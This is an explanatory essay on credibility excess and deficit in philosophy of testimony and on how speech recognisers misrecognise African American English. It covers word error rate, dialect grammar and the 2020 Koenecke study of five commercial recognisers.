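# Credibility excess and credibility deficit in speech recognition across dialects

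## Credibility, dialects and how speech recognisers are scored

A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns recorded speech into text. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, job interviews and court reporting among the settings where a recogniser's mistakes can do direct harm. Recognisers make more mistakes on some dialects than on others. Much of the research in the United States concerns African American English (AAE), which many African Americans speak. Researchers usually compare it with Mainstream US English, which schools, courts and the media treat as correct.

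In AAE, the *be* in "I be in my office by 7:30" marks a habit, so the sentence means that the speaker is usually in the office by then. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that a recogniser trained on little AAE may return "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which is good standard English but changes the meaning to a prediction about one morning. They offer this as an illustration, not as output they recorded. Someone reading such a transcript would have no way to tell from the text that the speaker had said something else.

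The speaker is the obvious authority on what they said, but seems to lose that authority when a recogniser gets their words wrong. It is less clear who gains it. It may be the people whose English filled the training recordings, or it may be nobody, since a transcription error is not an insult. The answer depends largely on whether the speaker's problem has anything to do with being believed.

### Testimonial injustice

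In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the term for a wrong done to someone as a knower when prejudice distorts how far a hearer believes them. Fricker's opening example comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who was going to marry him, suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. She suspects Ripley because he has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Injustice*). Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts."

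Marge is right, and Greenleaf misses the chance to learn it. He also wrongs her by treating her as someone who doesn't know things. Fricker allows that he may mean well, since he thinks he is helping a distressed young woman to be more objective. He draws on a stereotype of women as too intuitive to be rational, which both of them have absorbed from their culture and which can influence them even if neither would endorse it when asked.

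Marge suffers a credibility deficit, which means she is believed less than the evidence of her reliability warrants. A credibility excess is being believed more than that evidence warrants. Prejudice can cause either, and accent is one of Fricker's examples. Hearers take an accent as a sign of class or schooling, and from that they judge how much the speaker knows. Fricker doesn't think that accent often leads people to reject something manifestly believable. She thinks its effect is smaller, but sometimes enough to decide whether a hearer accepts what they are told. She holds that a single instance of excess does the speaker no testimonial injustice, but José Medina and Emmalon Davis have each argued, in different ways, that excess can be part of that injustice.

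A credibility deficit is not enough for an injustice either. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds the name listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to the acquaintance's views on a technical question in ethics. The acquaintance is also an ethicist, but works in a medical department. Fricker considers the mistake bad luck, or merely stupid if the search was hopelessly careless, but not an injustice, because nothing ethically bad went into it. She grants that this is largely a choice about words and that others may prefer to call it a weak form of injustice. The choice matters a good deal for speech recognisers. If an injustice requires prejudice, a recogniser's error must have some connection with prejudice to count as one, and a high error count alone doesn't provide that connection.

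Fricker's central case is prejudice about a speaker's social identity, which follows that person from one part of life to another. She contrasts this with journal referees who distrust a certain research method. Authors who use the method get less credit than they deserve, which Fricker still counts as a testimonial injustice, but the same prejudice doesn't also keep them from getting a home or a fair trial. Prejudice about dialect looks much more like Fricker's central case. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, describe research in which landlords, judging by voice on the telephone, offered fewer appointments to Black and Latino callers in neighbourhoods with more white residents. They also describe the case of James Kahakua, a speaker of Hawaiian Creole and English who had university training in meteorology and twenty years' experience. His employer refused to promote him to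 reading the weather on air because a white colleague supposedly had a better broadcasting voice.

Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, which arises before anyone judges a speaker's credibility. It means being unable to make one's experience understood because the shared concepts took shape without one's group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of post-partum depression before medicine recognised it. Husbands, doctors and friends treated women who had it with suspicion because they had no concept that would have made the condition understandable. The fault lay more in the shared concepts than in any one listener. Dialect fits this pattern a little awkwardly, because someone who says "I be in my office" already has a good form for the thought, as do the people they grew up with, and only outsiders lack it.

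### Accent, dialect and the standard

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. This difference shows up in recognisers' errors. Many speakers of English, not only of AAE, simplify the consonants at the end of a word, so that *test* comes out as *tes'*. *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (Scott, 2023) gives *Tess* as an example of what a recogniser may then write. Speaker and transcriber would agree that the word was *test*. The AAE sentence "They walking too fast", which appears in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), involves grammar instead. It has no *are*, and AAE grammar doesn't require one.

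Linguists call this the null copula, the copula being the verb *be* where it links a subject to what follows. They don't consider it careless, because speakers leave the verb out only in certain places, though it sounds careless to people who learned at school that every sentence needs its verb. Mojarad and Tang, following work that William Labov published in 1969, write that speakers omit *is* and *are* but not *was* and *were*, and only where standard English would allow a contraction. AAE speakers can say "she working" because standard speakers can say "she's working", but they keep the verb in "I know where he is" because nobody says "I know where he's". Among other restrictions, AAE speakers rarely drop *am*, although standard English contracts it freely.

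King and Rickford find the same pattern in Rachel Jeantel's testimony at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing her friend Trayvon Martin. Jeantel left out *is* in "I asked him where he at" but kept it in "the area that his daddy house is", where the rule requires it because it ends the clause. Many people who commented on the trial called her speech incoherent, but someone who was merely failing at standard English would be unlikely to fail so consistently.

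AAE also marks distinctions that standard English expresses with adverbs. The linguist John Baugh told the technology news site Built In that "they be happy" describes people who are habitually happy, while "they happy" describes how they are at the moment. Stress can also change the meaning of a sentence in ways that a transcript in ordinary spelling would not show. "She been married", with a light *been*, usually means that she was married once and no longer is, but with a heavy *been* it means that she has been married for a long time.

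AAE is not uniform, and not every African American speaks it. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* that early studies concentrated on working-class Black men in cities, and that later ones have found plenty of variation by gender, region and age.

Linguists see nothing in the structure of Mainstream US English that makes it more correct than AAE. Its standing comes from institutions and from what King and Rickford, like other linguists, call standard language ideology, the belief that one variety is proper English and departures from it are mistakes. People pick up this belief as early as grade school. It persisted even in a court ruling in favour of Black schoolchildren. In *King v. Ann Arbor*, the children argued successfully that their schools had ignored a language barrier between them and their lessons.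 The ruling took their dialect seriously, but as a starting point for learning the standard one. The judge ordered the district to identify the children who spoke Black English, improve their teachers' attitudes towards it, and teach the children to read Standard English.

Speech technology has a counterpart to this, though no court or legislature backs it. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, argue that the test sets developers use to compare recognisers amount to an unwritten language policy. Developers are much less likely to notice that a new system has got worse at a variety if the tests don't include it.

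### What a recogniser does

A recogniser first converts audio into a numerical description of the sound from moment to moment. It then assembles candidate strings of words and scores them, roughly on how well the words fit the sound and how likely they are to occur together. Older designs do the two kinds of scoring in separate components, while newer ones, such as OpenAI's Whisper, combine them in a single network. The user normally sees only the string that scores best, not the rejected candidates, which may include what the speaker actually said.

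The system learns its scoring rules from recordings paired with human transcripts. Whisper learned from about 680,000 hours of audio and text from the internet. These transcripts reflect the habits of the people who typed them. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared six transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE, four by people and two by recognisers, and concluded that a recogniser's output depends on decisions that human transcribers made. Some transcribers leave out every "um", some write "going to" where others write "gonna", and some replace AAE grammar with standard grammar. If enough of the training transcripts pair the sound of "she working" with the words "she's working", the system learns to transcribe it that way.

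But many errors on AAE don't standardise anything. Built In printed a snippet from a Stanford study in which a 67-year-old Black man from Washington, D.C., talks about his schooldays. He said "In second grade, teacher gave me nickname, Snake", which the machine transcribed as "With seven braids, He'd give me a nickname Snake". Later, his "I be sitting in one place" became "Me sit in one place". This drops the habitual *be*, as in Martin and Tang's illustration, but the result isn't standard English. The only change towards standard English is the added *a* before "nickname". So only some of the errors turn AAE into the standard dialect. Others are mishearings, which don't obviously treat anyone's speech as the correct form.

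### Word error rate

Engineers score a recogniser against a reference transcript, the human-made text that counts as right for the purposes of the test. The usual measure is word error rate, or WER:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. There is often more than one way to line up two texts, so the scoring program uses the alignment with the fewest errors.

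Suppose a speaker says "she working at the school", the reference transcript has exactly those words, and the recogniser returns "she's working at school".

| Reference | she | working | at | the | school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she's | working | at | (nothing) | school |
| Error | substitution | none | none | deletion | none |

One substitution and one deletion against a five-word reference give a WER of (1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.40, or 40 per cent. WER can exceed 100 per cent because a recogniser can insert any number of words that aren't in the reference.

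In the example, losing *the* is a slip, but writing *she's* for *she* adds a verb that the speaker's grammar doesn't need. WER counts each error as one word, which is part of why Martin and Tang object to the measure. In their own example, "I'll be in my office by 7:30" has one substitution in seven words, a WER of about 0.14, and the substitution changes what the speaker claimed. Dropping *my* from the original sentence would also give a WER of about 0.14, but would mislead hardly anyone.

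The figure also depends on the reference transcript. If the transcriber had typed "she's working at the school", the same output would contain a single error, the missing *the*, and its WER would fall to 0.20. Transcribers vary on points like this, so WER always measures agreement with one transcriber's version of what the speaker said.

### Getting the words down and being believed

WER measures how accurately a recogniser transcribes speech, not whether anyone believes the speaker. A speaker can be transcribed correctly and still be disbelieved. Greenleaf heard Marge's words clearly but didn't believe her, so a flawless transcript of their conversation would not have helped her.

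The reverse also happens. King and Rickford report a 2015 police transcript of a recorded jail call in which a speaker in East Palo Alto said "I'm fitna be admitted". *Fitna*, a form of *fixing to*, marks the immediate future, so the speaker meant that the admission was about to happen. The transcript reads "I'm fit to be admitted", which King and Rickford take as turning a remark about timing into consent. A person, not a recogniser, made this error, possibly without doubting the speaker's honesty. A trusting reader would be misled the most, because they would confidently believe something the speaker hadn't said.

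Jeantel was both poorly understood and disbelieved. She testified for nearly six hours, and her evidence played no part in the jury's deliberations. One juror told the interviewer Anderson Cooper that Jeantel often used phrases the juror had never heard. When asked whether Jeantel was credible, the juror said no. It is difficult to say how far the incomprehension caused the disbelief. King and Rickford leave open how much of listeners' difficulty with unfamiliar accents is real trouble with the speech and how much is bias about the speaker. They cite work by the linguist Donald Rubin suggesting that listeners can rate the same voice differently for comprehension depending on whether they see a picture of a white or an Asian face. If that is right, prejudice can affect hearing itself, before any question of honesty arises, and a listener who cannot follow may sincerely blame the speaker.

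Speech recognition also involves the person who reads the transcript. Suppose the speaker from the first example sees the transcript and protests, "I said I *be* in my office by 7:30. I never said I *would* be there that day." The reader has to decide how much weight to give the speaker's word and how much to give the transcript. A prejudice about how the speaker talks could easily affect that decision, even if the recogniser's original mistake involved no prejudice.

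## Whether being believed too much can be an injustice

When a reader trusts a transcript over the person who spoke, the reader may think too little of the speaker's word (a credibility deficit) or too much of the transcript (a credibility excess). On Fricker's account, only the deficit can be a testimonial injustice. In a 1998 paper she wrote as if both were injustices, but she says in a note in her 2007 book that she has changed her mind.

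### Fricker's reasons for excluding excess

Fricker accepts that people might properly complain of injustice when someone gets too much credit just for having a certain accent. A theory built on that usage, though, would have to treat credibility like wealth or health care and say that the speaker has taken more than a fair share. Sharing out those goods raises hard questions because there may not be enough for everyone, but credibility doesn't generally run out. A hearer who believes one truthful speaker can believe the next just as fully, and should believe each of them as far as the evidence supports.

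Her other reason is that being overrated can leave people worse off without insulting them as knowers. She imagines an overworked family doctor whose patients ask questions that need a specialist. They have nobody else to ask, and the doctor can't correct their inflated view without damaging their confidence. She also imagines a professor who needs criticism of a draft but gets too little because the colleague reading it admires her.

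Bad consequences are not enough to make something a testimonial injustice. Credibility deficits occasionally have good consequences, as when the future Roman emperor Claudius escaped political murder because people took him for a fool. A critic who wants to count credibility excess as a testimonial injustice therefore has to show that it wrongs someone as a knower.

Fricker concedes one kind of case in which being believed too much may wrong the person believed. Suppose a man grows up in a ruling elite, goes to a school that gives its pupils a distinctive accent and a confident air, and hears all his life that he is right. He may become so arrogant that he can no longer take criticism or change his mind. Fricker thinks he has probably been wronged as a knower, but only by the accumulation, since no single moment of flattery harms him enough. Because she is interested in single instances,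 she still defines testimonial injustice by deficit. Her concession also covers only the harm to the man himself, and leaves out the people he talks over and anyone whose word has to compete with his.

### Medina on credibility by comparison

Medina (2011) focuses on those other people in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice*. Medina agrees that credibility can't run short the way food and water can, but thinks excess still harms others because hearers judge speakers against one another. Medina calls credibility "a comparative and contrastive quality" in a passage that Picinali (2025) quotes at length in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*. If hearers place some speakers above the normal level, speakers unlike them end up lower by comparison, even if nobody has formed a low opinion of them. This may not show in any one conversation, so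 Medina looks at patterns that develop over time and between social groups.

Picinali finds two arguments in the passage and suspects that Medina conflates them. The first is that excess is unfair because some people get more trust than they deserve while others get only what they deserve. That would be true even if nobody suffered a deficit. The second is that believing one person too much can involve believing someone else too little. Picinali doubts that this always happens, but thinks it generally does between the two sides of a criminal trial. The legal scholar Jasmine Gonzales Rose, to whom Picinali is replying, describes a defendant from a racial minority facing white police witnesses. Any undeserved trust the jury places in the police disadvantages the defendant.

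A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that Anna says a door was locked and Ben says it wasn't. Each of them is right 80 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the hearer has nothing else to go on. If the door was locked, Anna is right and Ben is wrong, and if it was unlocked, the reverse is true. The odds that it was locked are therefore:

(0.8 × 0.2) : (0.2 × 0.8) = 1 : 1

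The hearer should be undecided. Now suppose that the hearer overrates Anna, at 0.95, but still rates Ben correctly, at 0.8:

(0.95 × 0.2) : (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.19 : 0.04 = 4.75 : 1

The hearer now gives Ben's statement a probability of about 17 per cent, when the evidence supports 50, even though no one thinks badly of Ben. To do him the same damage by underrating him, while rating Anna correctly, the hearer would have to rate him at about 0.46, slightly worse than a coin toss.

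Ben loses only because he and Anna contradict each other. If they were talking about different things, the hearer's opinion of Anna would not affect how much the hearer believed Ben. If they agreed, the hearer would become too confident (odds of 76 to 1 instead of the correct 16 to 1), but Ben would lose nothing. This supports Picinali's more cautious version of Medina's claim.

It also suggests that people may mean different things when they argue about whether credibility is scarce. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), which analyses testimony with the same kind of probability theory, distinguishes two notions of credibility and concludes that whether credibility is scarce depends on which notion is used.

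In Ben's case, the hearer rates him correctly but believes what he said much too little. Belief in two contradictory statements is scarce because their probabilities can't add up to more than one, but ratings aren't scarce, since the hearer could rate everyone at 0.8.

If a deficit means too little belief in what someone said, Ben has one, and Anna's excess caused it. Fricker could then count his case as a testimonial injustice, provided that prejudice led the hearer to overrate Anna. She considers only prejudice against a speaker, so she would have to extend her account slightly to include prejudice in favour of someone else. Her main example nearly requires this change. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man whom a white woman has falsely accused of rape. Fricker calls the trial a "zero-sum contest" between his word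 and his accuser's.

### When credibility runs short

The philosopher David Coady rejects the claim about scarcity. *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice* (Dyck, 2025) reports his 2017 argument that nobody could rationally, or even psychologically, give everyone maximal credibility all the time, and that people often compete for credibility. That is true, but Fricker asks hearers only to give each speaker the credibility that the evidence supports, and a limit on total credibility doesn't show that this is impossible.

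Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, is more specific about when credibility is scarce. Two people who disagree about whether a restaurant is open can both be credible, since one may simply be mistaken. But if a woman says that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he says that they had consensual sex several times, then barring very unusual circumstances one of them is lying, so finding him credible means finding her not credible. Expertise is also scarce, because the word would mean little if everyone were an expert.

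In one of Lackey's real cases, giving a man too much credibility did harm that a credibility deficit alone would not explain. A woman told the police that her sister's fiancé had raped her. The police charged her with making a false report and her sister with obstructing justice, and later dropped the charges. If the police had only doubted the women, they might have done nothing, but they had to accept the man's version to accuse the women of lying.

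Lackey calls the general problem distributive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads someone to distribute credibility improperly among the members of a group. Hearers may overrate themselves. In Lackey's example, male scientists correctly judge their female colleagues to be reliable, but always consider themselves more reliable, and so never accept what the women tell them. The men follow Fricker's rule about matching credibility to evidence when they judge each woman, yet they still shut the women out.

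Lackey compares this to a tax break. If every citizen is due $10,000, and Black citizens get exactly that while white citizens get $20,000 because of their race, the Black citizens have received their due but still have a grievance. The comparison supports the argument Picinali separated out, that excess can be unfair even without a deficit. But this grievance is less clearly about knowledge than the one in the scientists' case, where the women go unheard.

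Lackey also counts undue trust in experts as an injustice. In 1996 a court convicted Audrey Edmunds of the reckless homicide of a baby in her care because doctors testified that three symptoms could only have come from shaking. Research from 2001 onwards found other possible causes. Lackey thinks such testimony outweighed everything the defence could offer. This fits Fricker's theory less well because jurors usually have good reason to trust doctors, and Lackey grants that it fits only if expertise counts as a social identity.

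Some evidence suggests that favouritism matters at least as much as hostility. Lackey cites a 2002 experiment in which white participants compared a Black and a white college applicant, one with better school grades and the other with a better test score. More prejudiced participants gave more weight to whichever measure favoured the white applicant. The experiment was about admissions, not testimony, but a hearer could plausibly do the same with two witnesses.

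### A simulation of a group that overrates itself

Dyck sets aside whether credibility is scarce and considers who gets to be confident of the truth early. The argument uses a simulation based on a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is better. The doctors know how well the old treatment works, but not whether the new one is better or worse. Each doctor uses the treatment they currently favour, and they share their results after every round. Only patients who receive the new treatment provide evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck makes every doctor give up on it, they never find out that they were wrong.

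Dyck adds mistakes in reporting. Each doctor reports an outcome correctly with a probability of 0.85, and the others allow for mistakes by assuming some level of reliability, *c*. If the new treatment works with probability 0.5 + ε, a doctor who assumes *c* expects reports of success at this rate:

0.5 + (2*c* − 1)ε

Suppose the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time, so that ε is 0.1. If a doctor correctly assumes that a colleague's reports have a reliability of 0.85, each reported success multiplies the doctor's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.57/0.43, or about 1.33. If the doctor assumes perfect reliability, each reported success multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Reported failures divide the odds by the same amounts. Overrating a colleague therefore moves a doctor's opinion in the same direction as a correct rating would, but too far.

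In the simulation, members of a dominant group overrate one another, but everyone's other ratings are correct, so nobody is underrated. Dyck ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 12, 24 or 48 members and a marginalised group making up between a twelfth and a half of each community.

The more the dominant group overrated itself, the less often the community settled on the better treatment, but the sooner it did so when it succeeded. Dominant members reached 99 per cent confidence before marginalised members, and the gap grew as the dominant group overrated itself more. Dominant members were also slightly more confident on average throughout the successful runs. The marginalised group's speed showed no clear trend. Dyck concludes that this is an epistemic injustice, because everybody loses accuracy while the dominant group gets most of the benefit in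 speed.

The loss of accuracy is the more convincing part of this argument. Marginalised members weigh the evidence properly, yet they miss the truth more often because other people weigh it badly. Dominant members' advantage in speed is harder to call unfair, since it comes from being surer than the evidence allows. Dyck considers whether marginalised members could catch up by copying them, but objects that they would then have to reason against their own beliefs about who is reliable.

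The result also depends on the assumptions that everyone sees every report, that everyone is equally reliable, and that the marginalised group is never the majority. Dyck suggests that a small dominant group might lose its advantage. Because reliability is fixed at 0.85, nobody can overrate a colleague by more than 0.15. Dyck also assumes that only the dominant group overrates its own members, partly because white Americans on average show a pro-white bias on implicit association tests, while Black Americans show very little racial bias. If everyone rated everyone else the same way, the advantage would disappear.

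Other assumptions can even favour the marginalised group. A post on network modelling in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a model in which the dominant group ignores the marginalised group's testimony. The marginalised group ends up with more accurate beliefs than a community without that injustice, because ideas circulate for longer. Dyck claims only to show how excess could produce an injustice, and the simulation supports that.

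### Davis on stereotypes that flatter

Medina, Lackey and Dyck focus mostly on how giving one person too much credibility affects other people. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that the excess can wrong the person who receives it, which Fricker denies. Davis focuses on cases in which a hearer judges a marginalised speaker credible about something because of a prejudicial stereotype about the speaker's group.

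In the case she calls "Dryer Sheets", a man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. The woman says she doesn't know and doesn't work there. He answers, "I know you don't work here, but you're a woman!" In "Math Help", some American high-school students can't solve an algebra problem at lunch. They have heard that Asian Americans are good at maths, so they ask an Asian American student sitting nearby.

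Davis cites research suggesting that such stereotypes can do harm, though people often take them for compliments. Mentors and peers may discourage people from interests that don't fit the stereotype, and people may face harsher punishment when they fail at something their group is supposed to do well. But her main objection is that the hearer treats members of the group as interchangeable. The students have no reason to ask this particular person rather than another Asian American. They may not be hostile to anyone, but Davis follows the philosopher Ishani Maitra in counting hasty generalisation and failure to look for easily available evidence as forms of prejudice.

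The philosopher Uma Narayan, whom Davis quotes, had this experience as an Indian professor at Western institutions. Students consulted her about popular Hindi films and goddess worship in South India, though neither was her field. When white Westerners asked about Tibetan Buddhism, she began answering that she knew as little about it as they probably knew about Mexican Catholicism.

"Dryer Sheets" involves both excess and a small deficit. The man overestimates what the woman knows about laundry, but he also doesn't quite accept her word that she doesn't know. A defender of Fricker could say that the deficit is the real wrong. That reply doesn't work for "Math Help", where the student hasn't yet said anything for anyone to doubt.

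### Compulsory representation and exploitation

To show that these people are wronged as knowers, Davis must explain what that wrong is. Fricker describes it as objectification, in which the hearer treats the speaker as a mere source of information and no longer as someone who takes part in sharing it. This description doesn't obviously apply to people whom others are eager to consult.

Davis therefore turns to the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who thinks Fricker misdescribes even ordinary cases of disbelief. We don't accuse a misleading thermometer of insincerity. When we call a speaker insincere, we still treat them as a person, though a lesser kind of person. Pohlhaus calls such a speaker an epistemic "other", someone whose abilities count only as far as they fit the dominant group's view of the world. If they say something outside that view, the dominant group ignores or silences them.

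Davis keeps the idea of the "other" but changes the explanation, because her cases work the opposite way. Dominant hearers listen to the typecast speaker only when she offers something they think they couldn't have learned from their own experience. She may speak as a woman or as an Asian American, but not simply as herself. Davis calls this compulsory representation. The harm comes from making distinctive knowledge a condition of including marginalised people, though Davis doesn't deny that they often have such knowledge.

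Her classroom example is a real incident in which a Black woman was the only person of colour in a seminar discussing an article about Black males. When the discussion flagged, the professor turned to her and asked what her experience with this would be. Being put on the spot like this can make someone too anxious to say clearly what she does know, or angry enough to keep it to herself.

Such requests also take time. Davis uses the term epistemic exploitation for the extra work of educating others that falls on people from underrepresented groups, often without pay or recognition. She quotes an African American assistant professor of Black politics whom a senior colleague asked to join a forum on reparations. The topic was outside the professor's area of expertise, and other colleagues had advised against too much service work, but refusing someone senior felt impossible. Giladi, in *Epistemic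 Exploitation and Ideological Recognition*, also connects this exploitation with credibility excess, and sees it as a form of recognition in which approval and encouragement have gone wrong.

Many of these people also suffer deficits, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the excess. A Latina professor told a researcher that her department singled her out whenever it needed to present work on underserved communities, and otherwise ignored her research. Lackey offers a case of excess without a deficit. If people turn to a Black man as the expert on drugs simply because he is Black, they insult him as a knower, even if they don't think him ignorant of anything else. The insult is immediate and doesn't have to build up over a lifetime.

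This seems a good answer to Fricker's claim that excess never insults the speaker as a knower. It is most convincing where the topic is shameful. Knowing algebra is not shameful, so "Math Help" has to rest on Davis's point about interchangeability. One could also object that the wrong in all these cases comes from the stereotype, and that the amount of credibility hardly matters. The student in "Math Help" might be excellent at algebra, in which case the others have not overestimated her.

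### Prejudice behind a correct judgement

In *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, Luzzi (2023) accepts something close to that objection and builds a theory on it. In Luzzi's example, Kelly is a Black lawyer who went to Eton and Oxford and has a recognisably upper-class accent. Kelly's colleague Alex is prejudiced against Black people and in favour of upper-class people. The two prejudices are equally strong, so Alex believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Another colleague, Parker, reaches the same judgement without any prejudice.

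Luzzi argues that Alex has done Kelly a testimonial injustice and Parker has not, because otherwise one prejudice could make up for another. Kelly may never notice the injustice, but Luzzi compares it to someone stealing your passwords and failing to sell them. The thief would have wronged you even though you suffered no practical harm. On this view, the injustice depends on whether prejudice helped to form the judgement, not on whether the judgement was too high or too low.

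An earlier paper, *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* (Luzzi, 2016), reached a similar conclusion using a stranger example. Selma tells Hosni that there is a barn by the petrol station, and he believes her as firmly as he would believe anyone. But he is prejudiced against her group. He thinks its members' beliefs are true and reasonable but never amount to knowledge, because a divine being has arranged for them to be right by luck. So he accepts what Selma says but denies that she knows it. A more familiar example is a man who explains to a woman why what she has just said is true, as if she couldn't have had good reasons of her own.

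Whether Selma gets due credibility depends on what "credibility" means. She does if it only requires Hosni to take her statement to be true, but if he must also take her to know what she is talking about, she suffers a deficit and Fricker's definition covers her. Luzzi doesn't think Fricker says enough to decide between these meanings. Even on the stronger one, Kelly would not suffer a deficit, because Alex accepts that Kelly knows.

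A hearer's judgment of a speaker's credibility can also match the evidence they have only because they have avoided gathering more. Lackey imagines someone whose sexism leads them to avoid reading their female colleagues' work or listening to recommendations of it, and who then gives the women low credibility based on the little they know. Lackey calls this normative testimonial injustice. The proposed remedy is for hearers to consider both the evidence they have and the evidence they ought to have when judging everyone relevant, including themselves.

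### Correcting an excess

Davis doubts that hearers can solve the problem by adjusting their opinions. Fricker advises hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice to raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility, but that would make things worse for someone who is already a reluctant spokesperson. Lowering the estimate could easily produce a deficit, which Davis grants is worse than an excess, all things considered. Hearers are also unlikely to notice their own prejudice, since they tend to think flattering stereotypes are harmless.

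She recommends changing the setting instead. Hearers should notice whether a speaker is the only member of her group in the room, who has power over whom, and whether the same person keeps getting the same kind of request. People with more power should sometimes say less, and sometimes speak up for others without speaking in their place. They shouldn't assume they know what a marginalised person is best suited to contribute.

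Her warning against lowering credibility applies to marginalised speakers, not to privileged speakers who are believed too much. *Adjust Both*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, argues that hearers must sometimes lower such excesses, because a speaker who keeps one may still be believed over someone whose deficit has been corrected. Ben, for example, is already rated correctly, so he has no deficit to correct. The hearer could restore even odds by overrating him too, at 0.95, but would then trust both witnesses too much about everything else. It would be better to lower Anna's rating back to 0.8.

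### Which kind of excess favours the standard dialect

In a note to her paper, Davis agrees with Medina that theories of testimonial injustice should consider the wider context of a conversation, and that the indirect harm of credibility excess deserves attention. She says her account differs because the people who receive the excess in her cases are themselves marginalised, whereas in Medina's they are privileged and the harm falls on others.

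The advantage of speaking Mainstream US English is much closer to what Medina describes. If Anna speaks it and Ben speaks AAE, a hearer may overrate Anna because she sounds educated. This harms Ben because his word is weighed against hers. The harm doesn't depend on a flattering stereotype about AAE speakers or on anyone asking Ben to represent them.

Davis's account would apply if someone treated Ben as an authority on how all Black Americans talk, when he might know little about how AAE sounds in another city. This could happen in projects that record dialect speakers.

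Even on Medina's account, a difference in accuracy is not enough for a credibility excess. If a recogniser gets Anna's words right and Ben's wrong, Anna has received only what she was due, and the obvious problem is Ben's loss. There would be an excess only if the reader of the transcript, or conceivably the recogniser itself, trusted Anna's speech more than it deserved. A reader might do this by taking her standard grammar as a sign that she is reliable, or by assuming that Ben must have meant the standard sentence that appears under his name.

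## Five commercial recognisers tested on Black and white speakers in 2020

Most research on race and speech recognition still starts from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The five companies whose recognisers it tested have since changed them, so its error rates are out of date. But later researchers have kept its comparison of Black and white speakers, and have argued mostly about what causes the difference in error rates.

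### Earlier tests of YouTube captions

Three years earlier, Tatman had checked the captions on 80 videos by hand for *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017). In each video, a speaker described their linguistic background and read out words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as *caramel* and *lawyer*. The speakers were eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland.

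The captions were least accurate for Scottish speakers, and less accurate for women than for men. New Zealand has fewer people than Scotland and about the same income per head, yet its speakers had the second-lowest error rate, so a small or poor population doesn't explain the Scottish result. Tatman also raised and lowered the pitch of one American woman's recording to test whether women's higher voices explained their lower accuracy. Pitch made no significant difference, but there were only nine errors in 434 words, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

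The speakers in the videos didn't state their race, and Tatman chose not to guess it. Tatman and Kasten (2017) compared speakers by race, across four American dialects, in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*. YouTube's captions had the fewest errors for white speakers and for speakers of General American. Error rates for Microsoft's Bing Speech also varied between groups, but the differences were not statistically reliable.

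### How the 2020 study worked

Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists recorded to study how people talk. These speakers lived in Washington, D.C., in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina. The interviews with white speakers came from a separate collection, Voices of California, and these speakers lived in Sacramento or in rural Humboldt County.

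Human experts had already transcribed both collections, and the researchers used these transcripts as the reference. They cut snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from the recordings, in which only the interviewee spoke. Age and gender affect error rates, so they estimated how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, given only the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They paired snippets from Black and white speakers that had almost the same estimate and dropped the rest. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours of audio in all.

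The pairing matched the two groups on age, gender and snippet length, but could not match them on region or on how they were recorded.

### Nearly twice as many errors

The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems had a gap of roughly this proportion. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with rates of 0.45 and 0.23. Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was therefore higher than Apple's for white speakers.

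The averages don't show how often a transcript was nearly useless. About 23 per cent of Black speakers' snippets had a WER above 0.5, or more than one error for every two words, compared with 1.6 per cent of white speakers' snippets.

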